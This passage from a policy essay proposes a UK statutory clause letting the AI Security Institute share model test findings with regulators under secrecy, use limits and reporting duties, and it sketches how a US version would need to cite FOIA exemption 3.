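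Some supporters of regulation would disagree with the gateway. The blog post on regulating models proposes strict limits on information passing between AISI and a new regulator, so that developers keep trusting AISI. It adds that developers already trust AISI not to share confidential information with the CMA and Ofcom. If that is accurate, a gateway would change a promise that developers value. This is a good reason to apply the gateway only to tests that begin after the law takes effect, and to start with the regulators least able to punish a developer.

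### What the gateway should contain

A British clause could be short. It should settle these points:

1. **Power to share.** AISI may send a finding to any regulator on a list, for that regulator's legal functions, even if a contract forbids it. Ministers can add regulators to the list by regulations.
2. **Duty to decide.** When AISI makes a serious finding, it must decide within 15 days whether a listed regulator needs it, and record its reasons if it decides not to share. In an emergency it has two days.
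3. **Secrecy.** AISI, the regulator and anyone they tell commit an offence if they disclose the finding without authority. The ban covers AISI's own copy.
4. **Warnings.** A regulator may tell a firm or the public what they need to know to avoid harm.
5. **Use.** A regulator may use a finding to decide what to ask and how to protect people. It may not use the finding itself as evidence for a penalty, unless the developer lied, hid the fault or failed to repair it in time.
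6. **Return flow.** Regulators may send AISI information about AI incidents, under the same ban on disclosure.
7. **Reporting.** AISI must tell Parliament each year how many findings it sent, to which regulators, and how many tests developers refused.

The secrecy provision would protect developers more than any testing agreement can, because it would exempt the findings from disclosure under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists and researchers could then not obtain the findings through information requests, so the ban on disclosure should end after a fixed period, perhaps three years, except for trade secrets and attack methods that still work.

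The clause should refer to AISI by its function, as the body that tests advanced AI for the government, rather than by its name or department, because ministers have changed both since 2025.

Congress would have to write its version differently. A clause naming the FDA, the OCC and the FTC as recipients would supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. To protect findings from public records requests, the law should bar their release and expressly cite exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that another statute protects. Congress has required that citation in new secrecy laws since 2009. Without it, findings could be released on request even if the law promised developers confidentiality.
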